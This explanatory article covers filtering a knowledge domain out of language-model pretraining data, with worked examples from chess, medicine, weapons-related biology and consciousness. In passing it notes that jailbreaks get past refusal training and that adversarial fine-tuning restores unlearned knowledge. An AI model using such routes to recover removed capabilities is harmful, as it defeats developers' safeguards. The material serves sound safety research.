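# Removing a knowledge domain from a pretraining corpus: keyword, embedding, model-based and human filtering

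## What a clean data ablation is

A data ablation tests how part of a language model's training text affects the model. Researchers remove that part, train a model on the rest, and compare it with a model trained on all the text. The term comes from biology, where ablation means cutting out tissue to learn what it did. When the part removed is a field of knowledge, such as medicine or chess, that field is called the *target domain*, and much of the difficulty is in finding the text that belongs to it.

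### What a model learns from its corpus

A *pretraining corpus* is the collection of documents on which a model gets its first and longest round of training. These documents include web pages, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and files of computer code. Most come from web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies each page it reaches. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) describe filtering such crawls, for instance the public archive Common Crawl, as the standard way to select pretraining text. This filtering removes low-quality text and doesn't target any particular subject.

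Software then cuts the documents into *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that bears on weapons and trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, puts the number of documents at over 400 million in its plain account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*. A person who spent one minute on each document and never slept would need about 760 years.

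A language model is trained to predict text. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The prediction error is called the *loss*. A fact that helps to predict text is gradually spread across the weights rather than stored as a separate entry. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining? (2024)* describes this process as repeated exposure with forgetting in between, and suggests that models struggle with unpopular facts because the gaps between mentions are too long. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining (2025)* finds that how often a fact occurs in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *LMEnt (2025)*, which counts mentions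 of people and things more accurately than a string search does, finds that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets.

A document's presence in the filtered corpus does not show whether the model learns anything measurable from it.

### What "clean" asks for

A data ablation is clean when no trace of the target domain remains in the corpus and nothing else about the training has changed. A *trace* is any text, even part of a document, from which a model could learn something about the domain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Its training documents were in English with occasional bits of French, but researchers could still get basic French from it.

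It is hard to certify that no trace of a domain remains in a corpus, because the tool used to check the corpus is usually the one that cleaned it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. Their "0%" collection was one in which a particular classifier had flagged nothing, which does not establish that it contained no unsafe pictures. The model trained on it still produced unsafe pictures in 16.6% of tests, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on the unmodified collection. Most of the tests used prompts designed to provoke unsafe pictures. When the team removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 14.7% of the pool, the rate fell only to 13.6%. All four classifiers may miss the same pictures, but Friedrich and colleagues favour the explanation that the model composes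 unsafe images out of harmless parts. As some evidence for this, they report that only 1.0% of the admitted pictures were judged unsafe by a majority of classifiers that had not been used in the selection.

Nothing else may change because the ablated model has to be compared with a *twin model*, trained identically on the unfiltered corpus. The ablated model's score means little alone, and the difference between the two scores measures the effect of removing the data. *Finding Structure in Language Models (2024)* calls this design Filtered Corpus Training and uses it to study grammar. It removes every sentence with a certain construction, trains a model on the rest, and measures how far that model falls behind one trained with those sentences included.

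However, two training runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the missing text, such as their random starting weights and the order of the documents. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed 60,000 sentences, about 2.5% of a Wikipedia corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order and settings. As a control, they separately removed 60,000 random sentences, matched for length and word frequency, to measure how much of the damage came from shrinking the corpus. Across fifteen points of grammar, removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than the random removal did.

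In a large training run, experimenters also have to decide what replaces the removed text. Otherwise, the filtered model trains on fewer tokens than the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues matched the token counts by training their filtered models for slightly more than one full pass through the corpus, and in one version they replaced the removed documents with other scientific ones. Repeating text or changing the mix of documents introduces a small difference of its own, so experimenters can only approximate the condition that "nothing else has changed".

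### Unlearning and refusal training

Developers can also intervene after a model has learned the knowledge. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and users can often reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the refusal. *Unlearning* alters the weights to destroy the knowledge itself, but it is doubtful that this works. Rathi and Radford, surveying the field, conclude that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training to recover the knowledge.

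*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) directly compares models that never learned a skill with models that learned it and then lost it. The models train on the recorded moves of chess games, and the skill is answering a check, an attack on the king that the player has to deal with at once. Some models never received any training signal for these replies. Others learned the skill and then lost it through gradient ascent, which is training that raises the error instead of lowering it. Both groups then resumed ordinary training on everything except the replies to check. Within 12 steps, the unlearned models recovered to a competence of 0.81–0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the never-taught models moved by less than 0.03. When training on the replies to check was also restored, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as many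 tokens as models that had once had the skill and started from the same score.

The gap was narrower in models trained on ordinary web text, where the never-taught models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many tokens as the unlearned ones, but unlearning there had not reduced the skill to the never-taught level. The chess result matters more to an experimenter because it shows that an unlearned model can match an ablated model's score and still retain most of what it learned, so it cannot replace a model that never saw the data.

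Some methods fall between the two. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trains on a filtered corpus and interleaves steps of gradient ascent to push the model away from medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters (weights), an attacker then needs over 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring the model to the unfiltered model's level as after filtering alone. This looks like an improvement as a safeguard, but the ablation is no longer clean, because the filtered model has also undergone gradient ascent and its twin has not.

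### Filters and their errors

A *filter* is any procedure for deciding which texts stay in the corpus. The simplest filters search for particular words. A *classifier* is a program, usually a small trained model, that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category. An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A filter can use embeddings to measure how close a document is to known examples of the target domain. Scores and distances vary by degree, so someone has to choose a *threshold*, the cutoff that determines which texts are removed.

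Two measures describe how well a filter does. They come from the study of search engines, where, in the definition of Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of unranked retrieval sets*, precision is the fraction of retrieved documents that are relevant. For a filter, "retrieved" means removed and "relevant" means a trace:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{traces removed}}{\text{all traces in the corpus}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{traces removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

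Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a million are traces. A filter removes 5,000 documents, 900 of which are traces. Its recall is 900/1,000, or 90%, and its precision is 900/5,000, or 18%. The other 4,100 removed documents are not traces. The remaining 995,000 documents, the *kept pile*, still contain 100 traces, which are called the *residue*.

The share of correct decisions is useless as a measure here, because a filter that removed nothing would be right about 99.9% of the documents.

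Lowering a filter's threshold usually means fewer misses and more false alarms, so recall and precision tend to move in opposite directions, according to Google's material for developers. Rathi and Radford, who removed medical text, tried thresholds that cut from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Which threshold to choose depends on what the ablation is for.

### Three purposes, three tolerances

Developers ablate data to keep a capability out of a model. Researchers do it to measure what a body of text contributes, and some do it to test whether a model develops a concept it wasn't taught.

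If the goal is to keep a capability out, the 100 leftover documents in the example may be acceptable. Rathi and Radford find that even low-quality classifiers can be highly effective, given enough pretraining compute, if the developer lowers the threshold and accepts the loss of precision. Marosi and Antal left 3% of the usual amount of text about Rust, a programming language, in the corpus of a seven-billion-parameter model. The model was still much worse at Rust than a matching model trained on the usual amount. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76%, and 18% of the programs it wrote compiled, against 45%. Leftover text does make the skill easier to learn later. Chess models that had kept 3% of their lessons on check needed only a quarter as much training to complete the skill as models that had kept none. Harmless documents removed by mistake also matter to a developer,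 because each is useful text lost, but perhaps less than one would expect. EleutherAI's team removed about a tenth of its training data with little harm on most general tests, and came to think that removing too little is the more common worry.

Measurement is more sensitive to precision. In the example, the twin comparison would yield the effect of removing 5,000 documents, fewer than a fifth of which had anything to do with the target domain. Missing some of the domain's text makes its contribution look too small, while removing unrelated text makes it look too large, and we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Even a filter that removes exactly the right documents can leave it unclear why the model changed. *Stacked from One (2026)* reports that models trained without Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, predict text less well than models trained with it, and attributes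 this to the books being well structured and expertly written. If so, the comparison measures the effect of good prose at least as much as that of any subject matter.

Different parts of the training data can also teach the same thing, in which case removing either one alone makes it look unnecessary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* reports ablations of this kind on preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use after pretraining. Removing the multilingual examples reduced the ability under study more than removing any of the seven other categories, but no single category was necessary for it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining (2026)* estimates how much individual examples from 26 subject areas push a model towards its final weights. This takes less compute than an ablation because no data is removed,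 but it produces a ranking of contributions rather than a model trained without the text.

Testing whether a model shows a concept it was never taught leaves the least room for filtering errors. Linguists have run this kind of test the longest. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim that children master some rules of grammar with almost no examples, using models and controlling how many direct examples their training text contains. Others have proposed the same kind of test for consciousness, with all discussion of it removed from the corpus. If a model trained this way shows the concept anyway, the strength of the finding depends on the filter's recall. Even one missed document could explain the result, because the experimenter can't rule out that the model learned the concept from it. At the error rates of the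 small example, a corpus of 400 million documents would contain 40,000 missed documents.

Chess provides a clean example. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games in which no check ever occurs, and confirmed this by replaying the whole training stream through a chess program. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65–68% of cases, compared with 68–71% for models trained with checks throughout. They were weaker at telling legal replies from illegal ones. When Marosi and Antal paired positions so that the same two moves swapped legality, the models ranked the legal move higher on both boards in 65–78% of pairs, depending on model size, compared with 93–97% for the ordinary models. Because the training data contained no checks, part of the skill must have come from the rest of the game rather than from leaked examples.

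Natural language has no such check. An experimenter can't solve this by setting the threshold so low that the filter removes everything doubtful. Dai and colleagues removed sentences that did not contain the construction under test, by the rules they used to define it, and the models still got worse at it. A filter that removes too much may take away the material from which the model would have developed the concept. The model's failure to show the concept would then prove as little as a success with a leaky filter.

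## What counts as a trace of a domain

Whether a filter should remove a text as a trace of the domain depends on what a model could learn from the text. Nobody can tell that by reading it, so in practice the experimenter relies on someone who knows the domain. The text counts as a trace if that person, reading it on its own, can point to something it conveys about the domain.

### Explicit mentions, implicit references and leakage

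An *explicit mention* names the domain or one of its people, or uses one of its terms. A term here is an expression that indicates the domain wherever it occurs. "Sicilian Defence", the name of a chess opening, is a term of chess, but "king" is not, because it usually refers to a monarch.

An *implicit reference* conveys the domain's content without its vocabulary. "She moved the little horse two squares forward and one to the side" describes a knight's move in chess without using any chess terms.

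*Cross-domain leakage* is knowledge of the target domain in a text about another field. It is defined by where the knowledge appears, so the knowledge can be explicit or implicit. For example, a physicist's biography that mentions her favourite chess opening contains explicit chess knowledge. The fragments of French in GPT-2's training text were also leakage.

Leakage seems to be very common. Rathi and Radford trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A different classifier, applied to whole documents, labelled 18% of them as medical. So at least three quarters of the documents with some medical content were about something else, according to the document classifier. Some of the scattered medical tokens must be labelling errors, and a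 model learns very little from a single medical word. But in 37% of the documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were labelled medical, and that is about twice the share of documents that the document classifier labelled medical.

In *reconstruction*, the model infers target knowledge from texts that don't contain it. Suppose an experimenter removes every text about chess but keeps manuals for shogi and xiangqi, the Japanese and Chinese games that probably share an ancestor with chess. Players of both games win by trapping the opponent's royal piece. The manuals don't state any rules of chess, but a model that has learned both games could make good guesses about a related one. Similarly, the chess models trained without any examples of check still ranked the replies to a check fairly well.

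A filter that judges texts one at a time can't prevent such a case, because no single text causes it. Even a filter with 100% recall would correctly keep the manuals. The experimenter could widen the target domain to all games of this kind, but that would be a different ablation, and the model might still piece the rules together from other texts.

### Seven specimens

Seven invented texts make these distinctions concrete. The target domain is chess.

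| | Text | Kind of trace | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A guide to the Sicilian Defence | Explicit mention | Remove |
| B | A news report that budget talks "ended in stalemate" | Disputable | Usually keep |
| C | A bare record: "1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6" | Implicit reference | Remove |
| D | A story in which a man looks at the board and tips over his king | Implicit reference | Remove |
| E | A programming tutorial on minimax search that values pieces at 1, 3, 3, 5 and 9 | Cross-domain leakage | Remove, or at least cut the values |
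| F | The newsletter of a Russian chess club, in Russian | Explicit mention | Remove |
| G | A church history full of bishops, knights and castles | None | Keep |

Specimen A is an obvious case, and F differs from it mainly in language. F has to be removed even if the experimenter will test the model only in English, because models can carry some of what they learn in one language into another.

The record in C lists two moves by each player. White opens with a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn to c5, which is the Sicilian Defence. C therefore contains the subject of A without any English words. It could also count as an explicit mention, since the N stands for "knight", but the decision would be the same. The experiments with checks showed that models can learn a good deal of chess from such records alone.

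A chess player who tips over his king is giving up the game. Anyone who plays will recognise this in D, although the story never names the game. If the corpus contained no other chess, a model might learn from D only that a man knocked something over and was unhappy about it, but if a few other traces remained, it could learn how players resign. An experimenter can't know in advance which traces the filter will miss, which is a good reason to judge each text alone, by what an informed reader finds in it, and so to remove D.

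Minimax search, the subject of E, is a method by which a program looks several moves ahead in a game and assumes that each player will choose their best move. It works for noughts and crosses as well as for chess, so it counts as programming knowledge. The five numbers are chess knowledge, because they are the conventional values of the pawn, knight, bishop, rook and queen. Even if the tutorial never names the game, a model could learn from it that a rook is worth more than a bishop. A filter that can cut out passages need only remove the values, but one that works on whole documents has to remove the programming lesson too.

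G shares several words with a chess book but contains nothing about chess, so it stays in the corpus. If one chapter mentioned that the monks played chess after supper, that passage would be an explicit mention of chess in a work of church history.

B is disputable because the word comes from chess. In chess, a stalemate is a position in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, and the game ends in a draw. A model could learn from the news report that nobody wins in a stalemate, which is also true in chess. That isn't much, and the model could also learn something wrong about chess, since talks can resume after a stalemate but a chess game cannot. Removing every text that contains the word would also remove a lot of reporting on politics and war, and the comparison with the twin model would measure that loss too.

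B is harmless for a developer who wants a model that plays chess badly. It matters more to a researcher who wants to know whether a model can arrive at the idea of a drawn game without being taught it, because the report contains a word for the idea and part of its meaning. Whether to remove the text can therefore reasonably depend on the purpose of the ablation.

### Writing the rulebook

Decisions like these have to be in writing. Several people will label texts, or a language model will, and without written rules they will treat B differently from one day to the next. A rulebook lists the topics to remove and the neighbouring topics to keep, and then settles some borderline examples. One for chess might read:

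A filter for chess should remove text in any language about the game's rules, notation, openings, tactics and piece values, about chess games, players, clubs and tournaments, and about chess programs. It should keep text about other board games, including shogi and xiangqi, general methods for programming games, figures of speech taken from chess, and bishops, knights, kings and castles outside the game. Some cases are borderline. The filter should keep a politician's "opening gambit" but remove a novel in which two people play an unnamed game that any chess player would recognise. If a newspaper page includes a chess column, the filter should remove the column, or the whole page if it can't cut the column.

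A labeller compares each text with the two lists and, if they don't settle the question, follows the closest example. When two labellers disagree about a text, the people who maintain the rulebook can add it to the examples with the label it should get. The rulebook grows mostly in this way, because difficult cases are hard to anticipate.

Rathi and Radford had to draw a real boundary of this sort. They wanted to remove medicine and keep biology. They took their definition of medicine mainly from the topics in three sets of exam-style questions, which they also used to test the models, and concentrated on information that would be useful in a clinic. Set side by side, their lists show how fine the boundary is:

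| Medical, to remove | Not medical, to keep |
|---|---|
| Clinical information, symptoms, diagnoses, treatments | Pregnancy and childcare; wellness and meditation |
| Virology, immunology, pathology and disease | Public health and epidemiology |
| Neurology and neurological disorders | Psychiatry, mental illness and psychology |
| Medical genetics | Non-medical biochemistry or genetics |
| Medical devices and procedures | Cosmetic surgery |
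| Human physiology | Everyday references to anatomy; animal behaviour and cognition |
| The medical and pharmaceutical industries | Healthcare policy or education |

Some of these lines divide what a doctor would regard as one subject. An article about antidepressants describes a treatment, which should be removed, but it also belongs to psychiatry, which should be kept. A report on a measles outbreak will probably describe both the symptoms and the spread of the disease. The lists don't show how to classify such texts, so labellers need examples.

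The boundary between removed and kept text may even be visible in a filtered model's answers. When Rathi and Radford asked one of their models how adults get botulism, a form of poisoning by a bacterial toxin, the answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. One answer is weak evidence, but a model might well make this mistake if its corpus still covered psychology after text on infectious disease was removed.

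Taking the definition from the exams has the advantage that the filter and the test refer to the same body of knowledge. The drawback is that a low score shows only that the model lacks the medical knowledge these exams test. A model could fail all three and still know a fair amount about depression or how epidemics spread.

To label documents in bulk, Rathi and Radford turned their rulebook into instructions for Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. The instructions listed what did and didn't count as medical and gave examples. The model had to answer only yes or no to whether a document was "explicitly focused on medical science or research". This is narrower than whether the document contains a trace of medicine. A physicist's biography with two pages on her heart disease isn't focused on medicine, so the correct answer would be no, and the two pages would stay in the corpus.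 Medical text can therefore leak through even when the model labels every document correctly. Partly for this reason, Rathi and Radford use a different method to label individual tokens.

### Consciousness as a target domain

Exams help mark the boundaries of medicine, but consciousness has no agreed boundaries, and it is the hardest target domain anyone has seriously suggested. Consciousness here means that there is something it is like to be a person and presumably nothing it is like to be a stone. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, discusses whether something like consciousness would still emerge in a language model trained on text that never mentions consciousness. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised this question on a podcast in 2023 and credited it to Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders.

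Ordinary models are trained on countless people's descriptions of their inner lives, so a model's account of its own experience is weak evidence of anything. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a survey from mid-2026, gives an example. Cameron Berg and colleagues adjusted the parts of the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, that are associated with deception. When they amplified these, 16% of the model's responses claimed experiences. When they suppressed them, 96% did. The model's usual denials may be deceptive, or, as the survey points out, suppressing deception may only bring out a habit of claiming consciousness that the model absorbed from human writing. The experiment is attractive because a model that had never been trained on such claims would not have this habit.

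A 2026 proposal to carry out the experiment, eventually on a very large model, raised the question of what to remove. Philosophy of mind and arguments about whether machines can be conscious would have to go. It is harder to decide whether to remove ordinary statements that someone is conscious, is in pain or enjoys the taste of something, and harder still to decide about sentences that take an inner life for granted, such as "she wondered whether he had noticed". Each of these classes is far larger than the one before. Some words also look like traces but mostly aren't. The phrase "cost-conscious shopper", for example, gives a model little information about experience.

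Biology textbooks are hard to classify, even though they often avoid the domain's vocabulary. Suppose the rulebook removes the concepts of pain and pleasure, and a chapter describes only the behaviour of a worm pulling away from a hot needle. If the chapter is kept, the model would learn that animals detect damage, avoid its causes and remember where it happened, which is a large part of what people mean by pain. Removing the chapter on those grounds would also require removing most of the physiology of the senses and much of the study of animal behaviour. A rule could keep descriptions of what an organism does and remove statements about what it feels, but textbooks mix the two, often in one sentence.

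Šekrst argues that removing consciousness from a corpus would mean deleting every mention of subjective experience, thinking, understanding, reasoning or perception, as well as of consciousness itself, and that what remained would no longer be human knowledge. Šekrst also discusses WikiBERT, a model trained mainly on Wikipedia, as a possible test of what happens with less subjective material. WikiBERT can't settle the question because Wikipedia has articles on consciousness, as Šekrst acknowledges, and the model can't be prompted to write about itself.

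Fiction presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Characters in novels want things, remember, deceive one another and hide their thoughts, and first-person narrators write about little else. A strict filter would remove most novels, along with memoirs, letters and much ordinary conversation. The resulting model would differ from one trained without the filter in far more than the target domain, and it might not understand the experimenters' questions. A lenient filter would keep the stories and, with them, the idea of a private inner life, which they imply on almost every page. If the model then described an inner life of its own, it might do so only because the filter had kept those stories.

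The problem is smaller if the target domain is smaller. For example, many people have the peculiar intuition that it makes sense to ask whether another person's red might look like their own green, or whether a mind could exist without a body. An experimenter could remove discussion of these puzzles, keep ordinary talk of wanting and remembering, and test whether the model responds to the puzzles as if they made sense when someone describes them in plain words. This experiment would address theories of consciousness and leave open whether the model has any experience. A rulebook could describe what to remove, though it would need to handle fiction carefully, since ghost stories also describe minds without bodies.

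Even then, a negative result would be hard to interpret. Nobody knows whether a person who grew up without hearing any talk of consciousness would raise these puzzles unprompted, so a model's failure to raise them wouldn't show that it differs from a human.

A positive result has a different problem, because models may rebuild many missing concepts from the surrounding text. One suggested control is to repeat the procedure with an unrelated concept, such as love. Love is also hard to define and runs through most fiction, and its rulebook would have borderline cases too, such as loving pizza or a score of love in tennis. Few people would conclude that a model loves anything because it had worked out what love is. If models recovered the concept of consciousness about as readily as that of love, the experiment would have measured how well they infer missing concepts. If they recovered it much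 more readily, or in a form that the remaining text didn't suggest, that ability would not fully explain the result.

This control should come first, since it takes no more resources than the main experiment and provides a baseline for interpreting its results. But a single comparison wouldn't be enough. People show love through their actions, so a model may recover that concept from stories more easily than the concept of private experience, and the two may not be equally common in the remaining text. Several controls, using concepts that differ in how visible they are in behavior and how often they appear, would give a better idea of ordinary recovery.

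At least one researcher has started training models on text filtered to remove discussion of consciousness, beginning with models of about three billion parameters. Much of the work has gone into making the filters catch everything. Someone outside the project could test the filters by planting documents about consciousness in the corpus beforehand. There don't yet seem to be any published results, and *The state of AI consciousness research* lists none among the experiments it covers.

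## Keyword and entity filters

Searching for words is the cheapest way to apply a rulebook to hundreds of millions of documents. A *keyword filter*, often called a blocklist, flags any document that contains enough of the terms on a list. An *entity filter* searches for particular people, places and things, whatever name the document uses for them. Both filters are good at finding explicit mentions but poor at finding documents that discuss the domain without them.

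### Building a term list

Someone who knows chess could list a few hundred chess terms in an afternoon but would forget many others. O'Brien and colleagues instead extracted their terms from papers that experts had already sorted. The papers accompany WMDP, a set of exam questions on knowledge related to weapons. One collection holds 24,453 papers on the biology to be filtered out, and another holds 66,360 papers, most of them on general biology. After setting some papers aside for testing, they had 15,231 from the first collection to build the list from.

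The language model Llama 3.3 70B processed these papers one at a time and listed the specialised terms in each. It was instructed to include names of organisms, compounds and diseases, as well as laboratory methods and acronyms. It was also instructed to exclude common English words, words that many sciences share, and general words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common.

In a second pass, the same model received each term without its source paper and classified the term as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. This pass seems to have been lenient, because a published sample of 100 terms from the final list includes the names of some everyday laboratory supplies.

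The third step was a ratio test, which drops terms that are common in ordinary biology. For each term, it compares how often the term occurs in the two collections:

$$\frac{\text{target papers with the term}}{\text{target papers with the term} + \text{general papers with the term}} \geq 0.4$$

O'Brien and colleagues tried several cutoffs on a separate set of documents and settled on 0.4. There were about three times as many general papers as target papers, so a term spread evenly over both collections would score only about 0.25. A term that just passes is roughly twice as common, paper for paper, in the target collection, even though it occurs in more general papers than target papers.

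The result of such a test depends heavily on the comparison collection. If someone built a chess list by comparing chess books with books about other board games, "stalemate" would probably pass, because few other games use the word. It would probably fail if the comparison collection were newspapers. O'Brien and colleagues compared their target papers with other scientific papers, so the ratio test did little to remove terms that are rare in biology papers but common on the web. For those they relied on the language model's judgement.

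The final list has 6,178 terms, and the filter flags any document that contains at least two of them. The search is a simple string lookup that runs on ordinary processors, and it checks each document separately, so any number of machines can share the work. The filter flagged 8.42% of the about 410 million documents in the main training corpus, or roughly 34.5 million.

### What the measured recall leaves out

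On a test set made from the papers set aside earlier, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. When O'Brien and colleagues added web pages to the test set, recall stayed at 98% and precision fell to 44%. The test can't show that the list finds nearly all the target knowledge on the web.

The web pages came from about 75,000 that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled as containing target knowledge or not. The list had already flagged all of them, so its recall on the web pages was 100% by construction. The published figures confirm this. Working back from the percentages, adding the web pages raised the number of traces found by about 1,027 and the number of false alarms by about 6,636. The test set contains 1,027 web pages labelled as target knowledge and 6,637 labelled as something else. Nobody measured recall on web text without listed terms.

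These labels are more informative about precision. Llama labeled only about 11% of the 75,000 flagged pages as containing target knowledge, even though it was instructed to count borderline cases. If those labels are correct, almost nine in ten of the web pages the list flags are false alarms. The 44% figure is higher because the test set is mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them.

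The list's recall on the web depends on how many of the 375 million unflagged documents contain target knowledge. If 11% of the flagged documents contain it, the list has caught about 3.9 million such documents. If one in a thousand unflagged documents also contains it, the list has missed another 375,000, and its recall is 91%. If one in a hundred does, the list has missed 3.75 million, and its recall is about 51%. Even a careful reader could easily fail to distinguish these two cases from a sample of a few hundred unflagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure their filters' accuracy on the training corpus, because labelling so much text is difficult. They infer from the low scores of the models they trained on the filtered text that recall was high enough.

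The 98% recall on papers is also a narrower result than it sounds. About three quarters of the target documents in that test were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, articles or exams to add variety. For lectures and articles, the model was instructed to keep all the technical terminology, which is what the list searches for. In the chess example, this would be like rewriting a guide to the Sicilian Defence as a lecture on the same opening, and nothing in the test was designed to resemble the story of the man who tips over his king.

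### From words to entities

A keyword filter compares strings of letters, so it can't distinguish two things with the same name. *Entity linking* is meant to identify what a name refers to. First, named entity recognition marks the names in the text. The linker then looks up each name in a *knowledge base*, a structured catalogue such as Wikidata, in which every person, place or concept has its own identifier. Often several entries fit, as with "Jaguar", the example in *Contextual Augmentation for Entity Linking using Large Language Models* (2025), and the linker chooses between them using the context. The linker used for *LMEnt* compares the text around the name with a short description of each candidate.

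An experimenter could turn a linker into a chess filter by collecting the entries connected to chess in the knowledge base, such as openings, players, tournaments and chess programs. The filter would then flag every document that mentions any of them. Entries also list *aliases*, or other names for the same thing, which help the filter catch nicknames and spelling variants.

Aliases cause trouble when a filter searches for them as plain strings. For example, newspapers often call the American grandmaster Wesley So by his surname, but a search for "so" would flag nearly every document in English. *LMEnt* measured this problem on 1,000 Wikipedia entities, using a language model to judge whether the retrieved passages were about the entity. As more passages were retrieved, precision fell to 27% for a case-insensitive search that included aliases and to 84% for a search for the exact main name.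 It stayed above 97% for retrieval through linked entities.

In the same comparison, adding aliases made string search worse overall. But the judge saw at most 100 of the passages each method returned for each entity, so for frequently mentioned entities the comparison measures precision much more than recall. Aliases are usually added to find more passages, and an experimenter who cares most about recall might still want them.

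Expansion through related entries depends on the accuracy of the knowledge base. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) examined 21 linking errors and traced three of them to missing or wrong class labels in the knowledge base. If a chess player's entry gives her occupation only as "engineer", a filter that collects everyone listed as a chess player will leave her out, however well it analyzes the text.

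Linkers also make mistakes. According to *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025), language models tend to classify people's names as places when they look like place names, and often fail to detect names that resemble those of minerals or bacteria. The linker in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) sometimes chose an entry that was too broad or too narrow, or gave no answer when the right entry was available. In a chess filter, an entry that is too narrow does no harm, because a variation of the Sicilian Defence is still chess, but one that is too broad may do harm if it covers board games in general.

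Obscure names are the hardest to link. In *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents* (2025), one of the best existing linkers found only about 15% of the rarely mentioned entities. World champions are easy to link, but most people named in a local club's newsletter have no entry in the knowledge base.

### Retraining without the linked documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an entity linker over several pretraining corpora, then retrained a model without some of the documents it found. The result is early, and newer linkers have surpassed the one they used, but the experiment is close to the kind of ablation described here.

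"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" examines whether a model answers a trivia question better when it has seen more documents about it. The paper counts a document as relevant if it mentions both the main entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are Dante and Florence. In a manual check of 300 documents selected this way, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Precision was therefore about 60%, even counting both groups as correct matches.

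For the ablation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, drew 100 questions from each group, removed all documents relevant to those questions from C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, so removing those documents could lower accuracy only slightly.

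Removing the documents for these few hundred questions took out about 30% of the corpus, because many trivia answers are famous people or places that appear together in many documents unrelated to the question. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the models only on the affected questions, but that doesn't separate the effect of the missing documents from the effect of shorter training. A third model trained without a random 30% of the corpus would have separated the two, as in the grammar experiments of Dai and colleagues. There is still fairly good evidence that the documents mattered, because the damage was concentrated on the questions that lost the largest amount of relevant text.

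Later work has mostly improved the annotation or the control over the data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports from controlled experiments that the composition of the training data determined which phases a model went through as it learned to compare entities. *LMEnt* added *coreference resolution*, which matches expressions like "she" or "the team" to the person or thing named elsewhere in the document. This finds mentions that a word list or an ordinary entity linker would miss.

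Entity linking also takes a lot of compute. Linking and coreference resolution for *LMEnt*, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens, took five days on eight Nvidia H100 processors. At that rate, annotating the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for each model would take about 6,100 processor-days, more than nine times the roughly 650 it took to train one of the models on the same type of processor. The older linker that Kandpal and colleagues used needs far less compute. It processed 2.1 terabytes of text, probably about 500 billion tokens, in three weeks on a single machine with 128 processor cores.

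It may not be worth catching the indirect mentions. *LMEnt* found that, for facts that occur often, models were more likely to answer correctly when a larger share of the training passages named both entities explicitly. If models learn more from explicit names, a simple filter misses the less instructive passages. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns facts about named things, so it may not hold for knowledge such as how a knight moves.

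### The seven specimens

The chess specimens show how much the results depend on the choice of terms. The careful list in this table contains only unambiguous chess terms and flags a document that has two of them. The broad list adds the names of the pieces and words such as "castle" and "stalemate", and flags a document that has one term. The linker works in English and recognises only names.

| Specimen | Right decision | Careful list | Broad list | Entity linker |
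|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opening guide | Remove | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| B: budget "stalemate" | Usually keep | Keeps | Flags | Keeps |
| C: record of moves | Remove | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| D: man tips over his king | Remove | Misses | Flags | Misses |
| E: minimax tutorial | Remove, or cut the values | Misses | Flags if it spells out the pieces | Misses |
| F: Russian newsletter | Remove | Misses | Misses | Misses |
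| G: church history | Keep | Keeps | Flags | Keeps |

The careful list finds one of the five traces and correctly keeps the two texts that should stay. The broad list finds at most three traces but flags both of those texts. It finds D only because of the word "king", so it would also flag every document about a monarch. The texts are deliberately difficult, so these proportions don't predict the results on a real corpus, but the pattern of errors is typical.

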